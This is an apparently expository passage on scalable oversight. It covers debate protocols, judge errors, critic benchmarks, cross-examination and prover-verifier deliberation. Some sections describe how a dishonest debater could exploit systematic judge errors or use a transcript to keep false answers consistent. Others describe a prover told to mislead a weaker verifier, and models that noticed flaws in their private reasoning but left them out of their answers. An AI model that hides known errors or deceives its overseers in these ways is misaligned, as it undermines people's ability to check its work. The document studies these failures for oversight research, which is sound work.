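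If Alice always tells the truth and every split she makes is ρ-stable, her expected reward is at least 1/ρ^(d+1) after d rounds of splitting, whatever Bob does. The stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round so that, when Bob is finally caught, Alice gains more than she lost in all the earlier rounds. The guarantee also requires Alice to know the answer to every subclaim, so the problem of the physicist who is right for reasons that don't break down into steps arises again here.

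Stability was hard to define correctly. An earlier version of the paper used conditional probabilities, which made its main theorem wrong. Three of the current version's six authors found and corrected the error, and the new definition uses the unconditional probability that each subclaim is wrong.

The stability condition matters more in some subjects than in others. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that people should already be suspicious of an argument that relies on many imprecise judgements all being correct. This seems reasonable for medicine or social science, where conclusions normally rest on several overlapping pieces of evidence, but it isn't for mathematics, where a long chain of necessary steps is normal. A debate of this kind would be of little use for the OpenAI manuscripts that have no Lean proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring machine-checked proofs for the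 mathematical parts of an argument and keeping debate for the rest.

### Picking a subclaim at random

In 2026 Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same stable arguments. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob then calculates ρ, which measures how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in them. If ρ is above an agreed limit, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise Bob picks one subclaim at random and the debate continues with that one, until a single claim is left for the judge to check.

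Bob doesn't need an opinion about which subclaim is false, because he can choose one at random. If Alice is lying about the 66 papers, at least 17 of them don't support her, so a random choice has about a one in four chance of hitting a false claim. For other kinds of argument, he may need to choose some subclaims more often than others. The sensitivity calculation also gives the right probability for choosing each subclaim, and with these he has at least a 1/ρ chance of moving from a false claim to a false subclaim.

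With d levels, one run therefore catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρ^d. If ρ is 4 and there are three levels, this probability is at least 1 in 64, and 191 runs are enough to catch a lie 95% of the time. If each claim has 99 subclaims, the full argument has 970,299 claims at the bottom level.

The guarantee is also stronger than the one for prover-estimator debate. It holds for every question, whereas the earlier protocol could do well on average and still fail completely on some questions. Honesty is now each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, which should make training more stable. The protocol also specifies what Bob does, which removes the difficulty of finding a suitable Bob.

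Li and colleagues also prove that their protocol is close to the best possible. If the most stable way of splitting a claim has sensitivity ρ at every step, any protocol that treats the judge as a black box needs roughly ρ^d human judgements to settle the claim reliably. They therefore call their protocol *instance-optimal*, meaning that no other black-box protocol can do much better on any particular question. To handle less stable arguments, theorists would have to assume something about how people judge. Li and colleagues think it implausible that the methods behind Shamir's theorem would carry over to human judgement, but they leave open whether a weaker assumption would help.

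Repeating the debate is only safe if the judge is reliable. An honest Alice should win all 191 runs, so one loss is enough to reject her claim. But if the judge mistakenly rules against her in 1% of runs, independently each time, she has an 85% chance of losing at least once.

### Judges who make mistakes

Theorems about debate usually define the correct answer as whatever follows from the judge's judgements, so the judge is never wrong. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, drop this assumption. They study a model that makes a claim and a person who questions it, with no opposing debater. The person asks for details and checks them one at a time, accepting the claim after enough passed checks and rejecting it if a check fails or time runs out.

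Each check needs a known chance of exposing a false claim. Suppose a model claims that a conference schedule has no clashes, meaning that it meets all 100 requirements on a list. The organiser picks one requirement at random and checks it against the original records. If the schedule has a clash, this check will find one with probability at least 1/100, whatever the model says.

Zhang and colleagues combine this with the chance of human error. Let q be the highest probability that a false claim passes a check done correctly, and c the lowest probability that the person does the check correctly. In the worst case, a false claim passes every check done incorrectly, so it passes any given check with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q). They multiply these bounds over the checks and accept the claim once the product falls to a limit chosen in advance, such as 5%. The probability of ever accepting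 a false claim then stays within that limit, even if the model adapts its answers between checks.

Suppose a false claim passes each check with probability at most 0.8, human error included. The chance that it passes all of them is then at most 5.5% after thirteen checks and 4.4% after fourteen. But at each check the person may also fail a true claim by mistake. The table assumes that these mistakes are independent and that the model always gives a good answer when its claim is true.

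| Checks required | False claims accepted, at most | True claims rejected if 1% of checks wrongly fail | True claims rejected if 5% of checks wrongly fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 5% | 23% |
| 10 | 11% | 10% | 40% |
| 14 | 4.4% | 13% | 51% |
| 20 | 1.2% | 18% | 64% |

A person who is right 95% of the time on each check would throw out half of all true claims under this rule. Human error can also let false claims through. If the 0.8 applied only to checks carried out perfectly, a 5% error rate would raise it to 0.81, and the bound after 14 passed checks would be 5.2%, just over the limit.

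Better checks help much more than extra ones, but they aren't always available. In the schedule example, a false claim passes each check with probability up to 0.99, so even a perfect organiser would need 299 random checks to get the chance of missing it below 5%. Going through all 100 requirements would be quicker. The schedule is another argument in which every part matters, and random checking is no better at finding a single hidden error here than in a debate.

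The person may also want to follow up on suspicious answers instead of choosing every check at random. The model can influence these follow-up questions, so they carry no guarantee. Zhang and colleagues suggest mixing them with random checks. If half the checks are random, the 0.8 in the table becomes 0.9, and the person needs 29 passed checks instead of 14.

Splitting a task into small checks can still be worthwhile if the whole is too hard to check at once. Zhang and colleagues consider a person checking the product of two matrices, who can either redo the multiplication or run five easier random tests, each of which misses a wrong product at most half the time. Under their assumed error rates, redoing the multiplication accepts up to 6.2% of wrong products, while the five tests accept up to 3.3% but reject slightly more correct ones. The comparison depends on how hard they assume the multiplication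 is. When they halve the assumed difficulty, redoing it also meets both of their targets. Measuring real people's error rates would be more informative than choosing new assumptions.

Repeating a failed check before rejecting the claim would reject fewer true claims, especially if the second attempt is independent of the first. In that case, a person who wrongly fails 5% of checks would wrongly fail the same check twice only 0.25% of the time, and 14 checks would reject 3.4% of true claims instead of 51%. But a person who misunderstood the question the first time will probably misunderstand it again.

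### Mistakes that repeat

Even rare systematic errors matter, because a dishonest debater can exploit them. A judge who is wrong about only one claim in a thousand could still give the wrong verdict in every debate that ends at one of those claims. The model of Zhang and colleagues gives no protection here, because its c has to hold for whatever check comes next, and c is zero for any kind of check the judge always gets wrong.

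Stable arguments can tolerate some scattered errors. With ρ equal to 4 and three levels, if the judge has at most a 0.1% chance of error on each bottom-level claim, the conclusion drawn from the judge's answers is wrong at most 6.4% of the time. That calculation fails for a consistent error, which the judge makes every time on the claims it affects. Irving discussed the problem in a 2025 post, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, and a year later Brown-Cohen and colleagues still listed it among the areas where debate protocols need to improve.

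One possible remedy is to use several judges. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if each member of a jury is independently more likely to be right than wrong, a large enough jury will almost always reach the right verdict by majority vote. For example, if each of 11 jurors is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 92% of the time.

The same arithmetic makes a shared misconception worse. If a question misleads all 11 jurors, so that each has only a 30% chance of being right, the majority is right 8% of the time. A dishonest debater would steer towards such questions, and adding more people with the same misconception would make the wrong verdict more likely.

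Choosing jurors who are likely to make different mistakes helps keep the misled ones in a minority. If the question misleads only three of the 11, and the other eight are still right 70% of the time, the majority is right 75% of the time. Diversity doesn't help with mistakes that nearly everyone makes, such as common errors in reasoning about probability, and on a technical question the majority may outvote the one juror who understands it. Using models from different companies as jurors may not add much diversity, because they learn from much of the same text and may well share blind spots.

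## Tests of whether models can find errors

In the theorems, Bob can find the faulty gate, or at least pick a subclaim with known odds of being false. A real critic has to find the flaws by reading the answer. If the critic can't, a critique or debate gives the judge little beyond the answer. Researchers test this ability on answers whose flaws they already know.

### Four tasks on one wrong solution

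Finding an error can mean saying that an answer is wrong, locating the first mistake, explaining the mistake, or correcting it. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, give an example that shows how far apart these tasks are. The problem is to find a whole number n from 0 to 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. A small model's solution goes roughly like this:

1. The cosine repeats every 360°.
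2. So cos 568° = cos 208°.
3. The cosine is symmetric about 180°, so cos θ = cos(180° − θ), and cos 208° = cos(−28°).
4. An angle and its negative have the same cosine, so this equals cos 28°.

The right answer is n = 152, not 28 as this suggests. The mistake is in step 3. Cosine is symmetric about 180°, so cos θ = cos(360° − θ), and 360 − 208 = 152.

A model could solve the problem itself, get 152 and correctly call the solution wrong without knowing which step failed. It could point to step 3 but give a bad reason, such as that the cosine isn't symmetric about 180°. It could also see that the formula has the wrong sign and change the step to cos 208° = −cos 28°, but not know how to turn this into an angle, so that it explains the mistake without correcting the answer. A model can also correct the answer without finding the mistake, by ignoring the flawed solution and starting again.

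Zheng and colleagues reproduce a critique of this solution by QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba. The model places the error in step 3 and uses θ = 30° to show that the formula fails, which a judge could check with a calculator. It also wrongly takes cos θ = cos(360° − θ) to show symmetry about 360° instead of 180°. This mistake doesn't affect the model's score because the benchmark scores only the location of the error.

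In most benchmarks of this kind, models have to find only the first mistake, because the steps after it are hard to label as right or wrong. In step 4 above, for example, the trigonometry is correct but is applied to the wrong number.

### Flaws that a model notices but doesn't explain

A judge sees only what the critic writes, so critiques and debates depend most on how well a model can explain what is wrong with an answer. A model may be worse at this than at recognising a bad answer. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to measure the difference. They trained models at OpenAI to summarise what a text says about a topic, to predict whether a summary has flaws, and to write critiques. Each model learned all these tasks together, so it should have access to the same knowledge when it critiques a summary as when it writes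 one.

To compare the abilities, they put them on one scale, the quality of the answer that results:

- **Generating:** the average quality of a single answer.
- **Discriminating:** the model writes two answers, and the experimenters keep the one that it rates as less likely to be flawed.
- **Critiquing:** the model writes two answers and a critique of each. A person decides whether each critique is valid and how serious a flaw it shows, and the experimenters keep the answer that comes off better.

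Suppose 60% of a model's answers are correct. If the answers are paired at random, 48% of pairs will contain one right answer and one wrong one. If the model's own ratings pick the right answer in 80% of those mixed pairs, 74% of the answers chosen across all pairs will be correct. If people reading its critiques pick the right answer in only 65% of the mixed pairs, 67% will be correct. The seven-point gap would mean that the model's critiques don't convey everything it can detect about which answers are bad. In a debate, such a model might detect a false argument but fail to show the judge why it is false.

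Saunders and colleagues found a gap of this kind on summaries and on 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which the solver has to make every clause of a formula true. On six-digit addition and multiple-choice reading questions, critiques did better than ratings. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, but the gap on summaries stayed about the same size.

This is only rough evidence of hidden knowledge. Saunders and colleagues point out that a model might recognise the style of a careless writer who contributed to its training data, and mark an answer down without detecting a particular flaw. The comparison also favours critiques in one respect. A model can guess at flaws in its critiques because a person throws out the invalid ones, but nobody corrects its private ratings. So even a gap of zero wouldn't prove that the critiques include every flaw the model can detect.

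### Where the flawed answers come from

Natural mistakes are the most realistic test, but people have to find them first. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023), Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues built BIG-Bench Mistake, a benchmark of 2,186 step-by-step solutions by PaLM 2, a Google model of the time. The problems are simple, such as sorting words alphabetically or keeping track of objects as people swap them. For most of the tasks, at least three annotators with no special training marked the first mistake in each solution, and they agreed almost perfectly.

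Solutions to more difficult problems are much harder to label. ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions by twelve models to mathematics problems up to Olympiad level. Zheng and colleagues hired annotators with doctoral-level mathematics and gave them the reference answers, but kept a solution only if three of at most five annotators agreed about it, which meant discarding about 30%.

Planting mistakes takes less work than finding real ones, and the researcher knows from the start what is wrong. In *CriticTool*, Huang, Fang and colleagues (2025) test whether models can find mistakes in the use of outside software, such as calling a tool that doesn't exist or passing a tool the wrong kind of value. They collected some real mistakes, had GPT-4o generate imitations, and kept fewer than a fifth of the imitations after checking them by hand.

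*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) contains five datasets of long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and Lojban, an artificial language, with notes by experts on what is wrong in the flawed ones. Some datasets use flawed answers selected from those that models had produced. For others, models were made to insert flaws, which experts reviewed and sometimes rewrote. Researchers can use the notes to check whether a judge who rejects a wrong answer found the real flaw or was right by luck, and whether a debater on the correct side won with a valid objection or one that only seemed valid.

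### What the scores reward

In BIG-Bench Mistake, a model gets credit only if it names the exact step that contains the mistake or correctly says that there is none. ProcessBench measures the share of flawed solutions in which the model names the first wrong step and the share of sound solutions that it accepts. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of these two accuracies, which is twice their product divided by their sum. A model that finds 90% of the first errors but accepts only 30% of the sound solutions scores 45%, whereas an ordinary average would give it 60%. A model that objects to every solution scores zero because it accepts none of the sound ones.

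Neither score says anything about the quality of the explanation. *CriticBench* (2024) covers critique and correction as well as answering, but it judges a critique by its verdict. If the critic correctly says that the solution is right or wrong, the critique counts as good. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RealCritic*, asked people to rate CriticBench critiques and compared the ratings with the verdicts:

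| | Verdict right | Verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People rated the critique good | 55.3% | 14.6% |
| People rated the critique poor | 26.0% | 4.1% |

Tang and colleagues emphasise that about a third of the critiques with the right verdict were poor. More surprisingly, people liked 78% of the critiques that reached the wrong verdict and only 68% of those that reached the right one. If the ratings are reliable, the verdict is nearly useless as a measure of a critique's quality. If they aren't, people can't tell good critiques from bad ones very well, which would be a worse problem for any protocol with a human judge.

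RealCritic has a model critique a solution and then write a corrected one, and scores the critique by whether the new answer is right. A model can therefore get credit by ignoring the critique and solving the problem afresh. Tang and colleagues adjusted their instructions and added a check to discourage this, but a model that is good at the problems will still tend to look like a good critic. A critique that helps its own author correct an answer also may not help a judge who knows less.

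CriticTool tests separately whether models can detect, classify and correct errors. Claude 3.5 noticed 81.6% of mistaken tool calls but named the right kind of mistake in only 55.7% of cases. When correcting a call, it chose the right tool 84.9% of the time. Claude 3.5 is an old model, but this pattern is a good reason not to treat a detection score as a measure of how well a model can explain errors.

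### Scores from 2023 and from reasoning models

GPT-4, the best model that Tyen and colleagues tested, scored 52.9% overall on BIG-Bench Mistake. The models were much better at correcting a mistake when given its location, so the bottleneck in 2023 was finding it.

That is no longer true of most of these tasks. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) ran the benchmark on models that reason at length before answering, including OpenAI's o3 from 2025. The table also includes GPT-4's best result from the three prompting methods Tyen and colleagues tried.

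| Task | GPT-4, asked once about the whole solution | GPT-4, best way of asking | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching brackets | 17.1% | 44.3% | 88.7% |
| Logical deduction | 40.7% | 67.7% | 82.7% |
| Arithmetic | 44.0% | 44.0% | 91.0% |
| Tracking swapped objects | 62.3% | 90.7% | 92.0% |
| Sorting words | 35.0% | 44.3% | 64.3% |

Von Recum and colleagues compare o3 with the first column, which exaggerates the improvement. When GPT-4 reasoned about each step separately, it nearly matched o3 on swapped objects. The progress on arithmetic and brackets is real and large. Sorting words is still difficult, and ambiguous labels probably aren't the reason, because the annotators rarely disagreed about that task.

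Scores around 90% leave little room to tell good critics apart. ProcessBench was close to that point when it came out in 2024, with o1-mini scoring 87.9 and GPT-4o 61.9. Researchers still use it to test small models trained specifically to check steps, as in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026). The mistakes in both benchmarks also come from models far weaker than today's, so a critic that catches nearly all of them might still miss something like the sign error in one of the manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew.

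### Criticism that nobody asked for

In the tests described so far, the model is told to look for mistakes. In two benchmarks from 2026, researchers instead give it a flawed request and see whether it objects.

*MMPCBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 14 models that can read images would object to flawed inputs. One request was to identify a structure at the base of the skull, but the picture was a geometric diagram. GPT-5.2 confidently named a structure, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 pointed out the mismatch and asked for clarification. On average, the models objected to only 33.2% of the 3,146 flawed inputs. The Qwen3-VL models did best, objecting to 53% to 60%. GPT-5.1 objected to 31.7%, but when it did object, its diagnosis was usually right, averaging 1.79 points out of 2.

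Some models identified the flaw during their private reasoning but left it out of the answer, apparently to comply with the request. This failure differs from the one Saunders and colleagues measured, because these models had already put the flaw into words, which theirs may have been unable to do. In most debates and critiques, the judge doesn't see the private reasoning, so either failure would leave the flaw unreported.

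RPCBench does the same for recommendation requests. Chen, Wu and Chang (2026) wrote 4,623 requests with a faulty premise, each paired with the data available to the model. For example, a user wants a book with print larger than 12 points, but the catalogue doesn't list print sizes. Eleven models noticed the problem in 51.5% of cases on average. Two old Llama models scored about 20%, and the other nine, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored between 54% and 60%.

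The nine models ended up oddly close together, given that they differ so much in size and come from five companies and more than one country. This may be because many of the remaining requests aren't clearly flawed. The models did worst on requests that leave out necessary information, and an assistant that makes a sensible guess in those cases may be doing what most users want. MMPCBench also gives a model no credit for noticing a bad question if the model fixes it without saying so.

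Neither benchmark shows how well a critic would do in a debate, because debate critics are told to look for faults. Both are more relevant to direct answering and to questions that contain a false premise, since two debaters may argue for opposite answers without either questioning the premise.

### Invented faults and wrong labels

The main detection scores in MMPCBench and RPCBench cover only flawed inputs, so a model that objected to every request would score 100% but be useless to a judge. Tyen and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem when they had models check each step separately. The models found more mistakes but also rejected more solutions that had none. Each extra check is another chance of a false alarm, as it was for the person checking claims in Zhang and colleagues' model.

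The mix of questions can also hide the problem. For most tasks in BIG-Bench Mistake, 85% of the solutions have a wrong final answer. A model that calls every solution wrong scores 78 on one of Tyen and colleagues' measures. On arithmetic, GPT-4 scored between 73 and 80 on the same measure, depending on how it was asked.

The easiest way to label a solution is to check its final answer, but a solution can contain mistakes and still reach the right answer. Among solutions that did reach the right answer, Zheng and colleagues found mistakes in 51.8% of those for their hardest set of problems and 3.5% of those for grade-school problems. A benchmark that relied on final answers would label all of these flawed solutions as sound and penalise a critic for finding real mistakes.

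More recent frontier models sometimes reach correct answers through invalid shortcuts, such as guessing a formula and checking that it fits. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) classify between 8.2% and 44.1% of correct answers, depending on the model, as the result of such shortcuts. They consider these figures too low because their automatic judge found only 61% of the shortcuts that human experts had identified.

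But their main mathematical example shows how debatable such labels can be. The task is to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. A model took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tried nearby primes until their product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it avoids the number theory the problem was supposed to test. The solution is still a valid proof, since a number has only one factorisation into primes. Whether a critic should accept it therefore depends on whether the critic is looking for errors or for the intended method.

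Discarding cases on which experts disagree avoids bad labels, but it makes the test easier and removes just the kind of answer for which a judge would want a critic. The first three annotators agreed on less than half of the flawed solutions in the hardest part of ProcessBench, and annotators never agreed on many other solutions, which were discarded.

MMPCBench and RPCBench both use panels of three models to grade explanations of mistakes. The panels agreed with human annotators on 78% and 82.6% of sampled cases respectively, so differences of a few points between the tested models' scores mean little.

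### Planted mistakes and the model's own

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, looked inside models for the mechanism that detects mistakes. They put a false sum such as 3 + 4 = 6 into a model's reasoning and let it continue. In one case the reasoning reached a wrong total of $20, but the model then gave the correct answer, $18, without mentioning a mistake. Three versions of DeepSeek-R1 did this on 55% to 78% of grade-school problems and explicitly corrected the mistake on fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B explicitly corrected it on 42.7%.

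The models might have remembered the answers or ignored the faulty reasoning. Phan and colleagues tested for this by using new problems and by hiding the original question so that the model had only the corrupted reasoning. The model still recovered in some cases.

They then recorded the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes at each layer, while it wrote its final answer. For each layer, they averaged the activations over runs in which the model had silently recovered from a planted mistake, and subtracted the average over runs on the same problems without a planted mistake. They call the resulting direction in activation space the *critique vector*. In Qwen3-4B, the words most closely associated with it include "wrongly", "Nope" and "Actually".

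Adding the critique vector to a model's activations also changes its behavior. The activation h at some layer is replaced with h + αv, where v is the critique vector and α sets the strength. Models got better at identifying mistakes when α was positive and worse when it was negative.

This is good evidence that the direction affects error-finding, but the direction may not represent criticism itself. Every recovered run contained a planted mistake and none of the comparison runs did, so the direction might partly represent reasoning that looks corrupted. Phan and colleagues reply that the activations also differ between corrupted runs that recovered and those that didn't. This supports their interpretation, but the problems on which a model fails to recover are probably harder for it, which could also affect the activations.

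Models were much worse at recovering from their own mistakes. Without interference, the 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 reached a wrong conclusion in its reasoning on 17.5% of the grade-school problems, and it gave the right final answer to only about one in nine of those. For the three other models, that share was between 5% and 9%, though these figures come from few cases.

Some of this difference comes from the choice of problems. A researcher can plant a mistake in a problem the model finds easy, whereas the model's own mistakes are mostly on problems it finds hard. Von Recum and colleagues planted false steps and invented facts only in problems that all the models they tested had solved, and found that the models nearly always recovered. Recovery seemed to depend partly on expressions of doubt such as "wait". When another model paraphrased the reasoning and removed many of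 these expressions, accuracy fell even though the content was the same.

These experiments concern a model's own reasoning, and a critic that reads another model's answer may not miss the same mistakes. But the results suggest that a critic's score on planted mistakes will often overstate how well it finds natural ones. A fair comparison would use both kinds of mistake in problems of equal difficulty. *FindTheFlaws* doesn't allow this comparison because its natural and planted flaws are in different datasets, and a critic might do better on one dataset just because it knows the subject.

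## Questioning a model to expose inconsistent answers

An examiner can question a model about its answer and look for contradictions, whereas a critic works from the finished answer. The premise is that a false claim is more likely than a true one to contradict other things the model says. True statements never contradict each other, so a true claim is consistent with everything else the model gets right. A false claim will contradict some of the model's correct answers, unless the examiner never asks the relevant questions or the model gets those wrong too.

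Suppose 20 of a model's 100 claims are false, and questioning turns up a contradiction for 12 of the false claims and 8 of the 80 true ones. A claim then has a 60% chance of being false if questioning turned up a contradiction and a 10% chance if it didn't, compared with 20% before questioning. Either result helps the judge assess the claim, but neither proves it true or false.

The judge can notice a contradiction without knowing the right answer. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) recommends checking for contradictions when a model's correctness is hard to measure, as with chess programs that play better than any person or models that forecast events. If a model gives an event a 40% chance of happening by 2030 and a 30% chance of happening by 2035, at least one figure is wrong, and anyone can see this without waiting for either date. A single contradiction shows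 that a model is inconsistent, but proving that a model is consistent is usually too hard.

### One model questions another

*LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) presents a protocol for questioning a model to expose inconsistent answers. The same model can play both examiner and examinee, with different instructions for each role.

1. The model answers a question in the form of a claim. In one case it claimed that the Greek god of marriage is Hera.
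2. The examiner reads the claim and writes questions about it. Here it asked who the god of marriage is, who Zeus's wife is, whether Hera has any link with marriage, and which other gods do.
3. The model answers them. It now named Hymenaeus as the god of marriage, and described Hera as Zeus's wife and the goddess of marriage.
4. The examiner asks follow-up questions if it has any, for at most five turns. Here it asked for more about Hymenaeus.
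5. The examiner declares the claim correct or incorrect. If it gives no clear verdict, which happened in 9% to 15% of examinations, the claim counts as rejected.

In a variant, they ran the examination three times and rejected the claim if at least two of the three verdicts went against it.

Good questions approach a claim indirectly. Suppose a model answers that a town's bridge opened in 1931. The examiner asks who opened it, and the model names a mayor, Anna Holt. Asked when Holt was in office, the model answers 1946 to 1952. The examiner then asks how people used to cross the river, and the model describes a ferry that ran until the bridge replaced it in 1948. Both replies fit an opening in 1948 but not in 1931, so the examiner rejects 1931. The examiner could be wrong, but only if the model made errors about both the mayor and the ferry that happened to agree.

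Cohen and colleagues tested the protocol on 1,000 questions from each of the benchmarks LAMA, TriviaQA, Natural Questions and PopQA. The questions have short factual answers, such as where a place is or who wrote a film. *Precision* is the share of rejected claims that were false, and *recall* is the share of false claims that the examiner rejected. The table shows the three-run vote with ChatGPT in both roles, next to a baseline in which the experimenters just asked the model whether it was sure.

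| Benchmark | ChatGPT's claims that were false | "Are you sure?": precision, recall | Examination: precision, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 19.1% | 82.3%, 25.2% | 86.6%, 75.8% |
| TriviaQA | 22.8% | 79.9%, 17.9% | 84.5%, 80.8% |
| Natural Questions | 46.7% | 85.2%, 29.1% | 82.3%, 76.1% |
| PopQA | 54.4% | 78.4%, 35.7% | 87.0%, 84.0% |

ChatGPT usually stood by its false claims when asked directly, but questions about related facts exposed most of them. This questioning also outperformed the other baselines. Telling ChatGPT to say "I don't know" when unsure caught between half and two-thirds of its false claims, and 49% to 70% of the claims it flagged were false. For GPT-3, the experimenters could also flag claims using the probability the model gave to its own words. This caught 70% to 86% of false claims, but on two benchmarks about 60% of the claims it flagged were true.

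An examiner with high precision can still reject many true claims. On PopQA, the figures in the table imply that the examiner rejected about 15% of the true claims, compared with about 3% on LAMA.

Cohen and colleagues credit the follow-up questions with much of the success, but most of the gain may come from voting. With GPT-3 in both roles, F1 on Natural Questions was 78.0 with follow-ups and a vote over three runs, and 68.3 without follow-ups. A single examination with follow-ups scored 68.5, only 0.2 higher, and the difference was similarly small on two of the other benchmarks.

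These results are from 2023, and the models made mistakes that current models rarely make. The examiner rejected 87% to 99% of the false answers that ChatGPT was told to make up, compared with 76% to 84% of its real mistakes. One made-up claim was that Fontenay, a place in France, is in Antarctica. As with planted reasoning errors, a model that invents a falsehood on request often still gives the correct information when asked a related question.

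Cohen and colleagues also read 96 of the examinations. In about 80% of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, the model had given at least one wrong answer during questioning. One model generated the claim that an octahedron has eight vertices. When asked again, it repeated the number and added that three edges meet at each vertex. Both numbers are wrong, since an octahedron has six vertices with four edges at each, but they are consistent with each other because they describe a cube.

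In Cohen and colleagues' experiments, the examined model could see the earlier questions and its own replies, unlike the separate copies in Barnes and Christiano's version of cross-examination. Cohen and colleagues' models had no instruction to mislead anyone, but a deceptive model could use the transcript to keep each new answer consistent with its earlier ones.

### Questions built from an explanation

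An examiner that writes its own questions may ask about things that can't reveal a contradiction. Villa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this with *Cross-Examiner*, which builds questions from statements the model has already made. It starts with a multiple-choice question, the model's answer and the model's explanation, and breaks the text into facts with a subject, a verb and an object. It then turns linked facts into yes-or-no questions and works out which answers would be consistent with them. Any other reply counts as an inconsistency.

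In one question, a Jewish person at a charity dinner is donating items for auction and a Sikh person is handing out flyers, and the model has to identify who is giving. Its explanation was that the Jewish person was donating items and therefore giving, but it chose the Sikh person. Cross-Examiner generated the question "Is donating items giving?" with "no" as the expected answer, since "yes" would undermine the model's choice. It also asked whether donating items implies giving them, this time expecting "yes", in line with the explanation. The sensible reply to both questions is "yes", which doesn't match the first expected answer. This mismatch is the right result because the model's explanation contradicts its choice.

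Villa and colleagues compared these questions with ones that a language model wrote unaided. Three people rated each question, and a top rating required both a clear yes-or-no question that could reveal a contradiction and a correct expected answer. The best version of Cross-Examiner earned top ratings from at least two raters in 45.0% of attempts, compared with 38.3% for the best version of the language model alone. Cross-Examiner failed to produce a usable question and expected answer in 30.0% of attempts, compared with 6.7% for the language model. Software can detect these failures, and when they are excluded, the top-rated shares rise to 64% and 41%.

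The comparison used only 20 starting questions, so 45.0% means 18 questions out of 40 and 38.3% means 23 out of 60. Villa and colleagues also picked the best of many versions using the same 20 questions, and they tried more versions of Cross-Examiner than of the alternative. More importantly, they rated the questions but did not measure whether models that gave inconsistent replies were more often wrong, which must be true for a well-made question to be useful to a judge.

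### Defending an answer claim by claim

*Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) introduces *prover-verifier deliberation*, which borrows its roles from interactive proofs. The prover chooses an answer to a multiple-choice question and supports it with three to five short claims. The verifier, usually a weaker model, accepts the argument, rejects it, or challenges the claim it finds most suspicious. After a challenge, the prover defends that claim or changes its answer. If the verifier hasn't decided after 12 turns, the answer counts as rejected.

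In one example, the question asks how to design a quick test for a retrovirus, which stores its genes as RNA. The prover chose the option of converting the RNA to DNA before sequencing it, and claimed this step was necessary. The verifier objected that modern machines can read RNA directly. The prover conceded this but replied that conversion is the standard method in clinics, and the verifier accepted.

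The prover gave up one of its claims, but its answer was right and the run counts as "accepted without revision" because only a change of answer counts as a revision. Sedoc and colleagues treat answers accepted without revision as the trustworthy ones and compare their accuracy with that of the rest. They used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and 513 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test by experts in many fields. Zhang and colleagues, the same three researchers, published the figures below in September 2026, except for the accuracies on Humanity's Last Exam.

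| Test | Prover, verifier | Accuracy if accepted without revision | Accuracy of the rest | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93.5% | 51.1% | 42.4 (31.0 to 53.5) |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 97.6% | 62.8% | 34.8 (25.5 to 44.3) |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 97.3% | 90.7% | 6.6 (−0.1 to 13.7) |
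| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2% | 22.3% | −7.1 (−13.9 to 0.1) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.0% | 31.0% | 27.9 (19.6 to 36.3) |

For the first pair, the main results in *Trust but Verify* are instead 84.2% and 52.2%, so the size of that gap is uncertain, but it is large either way.

On GPQA Diamond, acceptance by the verifier was good evidence that an answer was correct for two pairs. The third pair's prover was right so often that the verdict added little, and 78 of the 86 answers outside the accepted group were also correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 32.1% of Sonnet's false first answers without revision and only 25.0% of its true ones. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it couldn't assess at all. This is plausible, but the interval for the difference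 just includes zero, so the verdict may have been uninformative. Even the stronger pair's verifier accepted 36.9% of false first answers.

Asking the same question several times worked about as well as deliberation. Sonnet gave the same answer in all eight attempts on 72% of GPQA Diamond questions, and 91.5% of those answers were right. A stricter version of the deliberation, in which Haiku challenged by default, accepted 65% of answers, of which 89.9% were right. This version needed about six model calls per question, compared with eight for repeated questioning.

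The two methods miss different errors, which is a reason to combine them. Sonnet's answers were unanimous but wrong on 12 questions. The stricter deliberation did not accept eight of these wrong answers, but it also did not accept 27 unanimous answers that were right.

In two further tests, Zhang and colleagues gave Sonnet the correct answer to each GPQA Diamond question and told it to defend a wrong one. Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 runs, or 6.1%. When they also told Sonnet to make its defence convincing and said that the verifier was a smaller model, Haiku accepted it in 18 runs, or 9.1%. The difference between the two tests could easily be due to chance.

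Haiku did worse against Sonnet's unprompted mistakes than against its assigned wrong answers, accepting seven out of 47, or 14.9%. Seven cases are too few to be sure of the difference, but it would fit the pattern seen with planted reasoning errors, since the assigned wrong answers cover easy questions as well as hard ones. Neither figure shows how well Haiku would do against a model trained to deceive it.

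### What consistency leaves open

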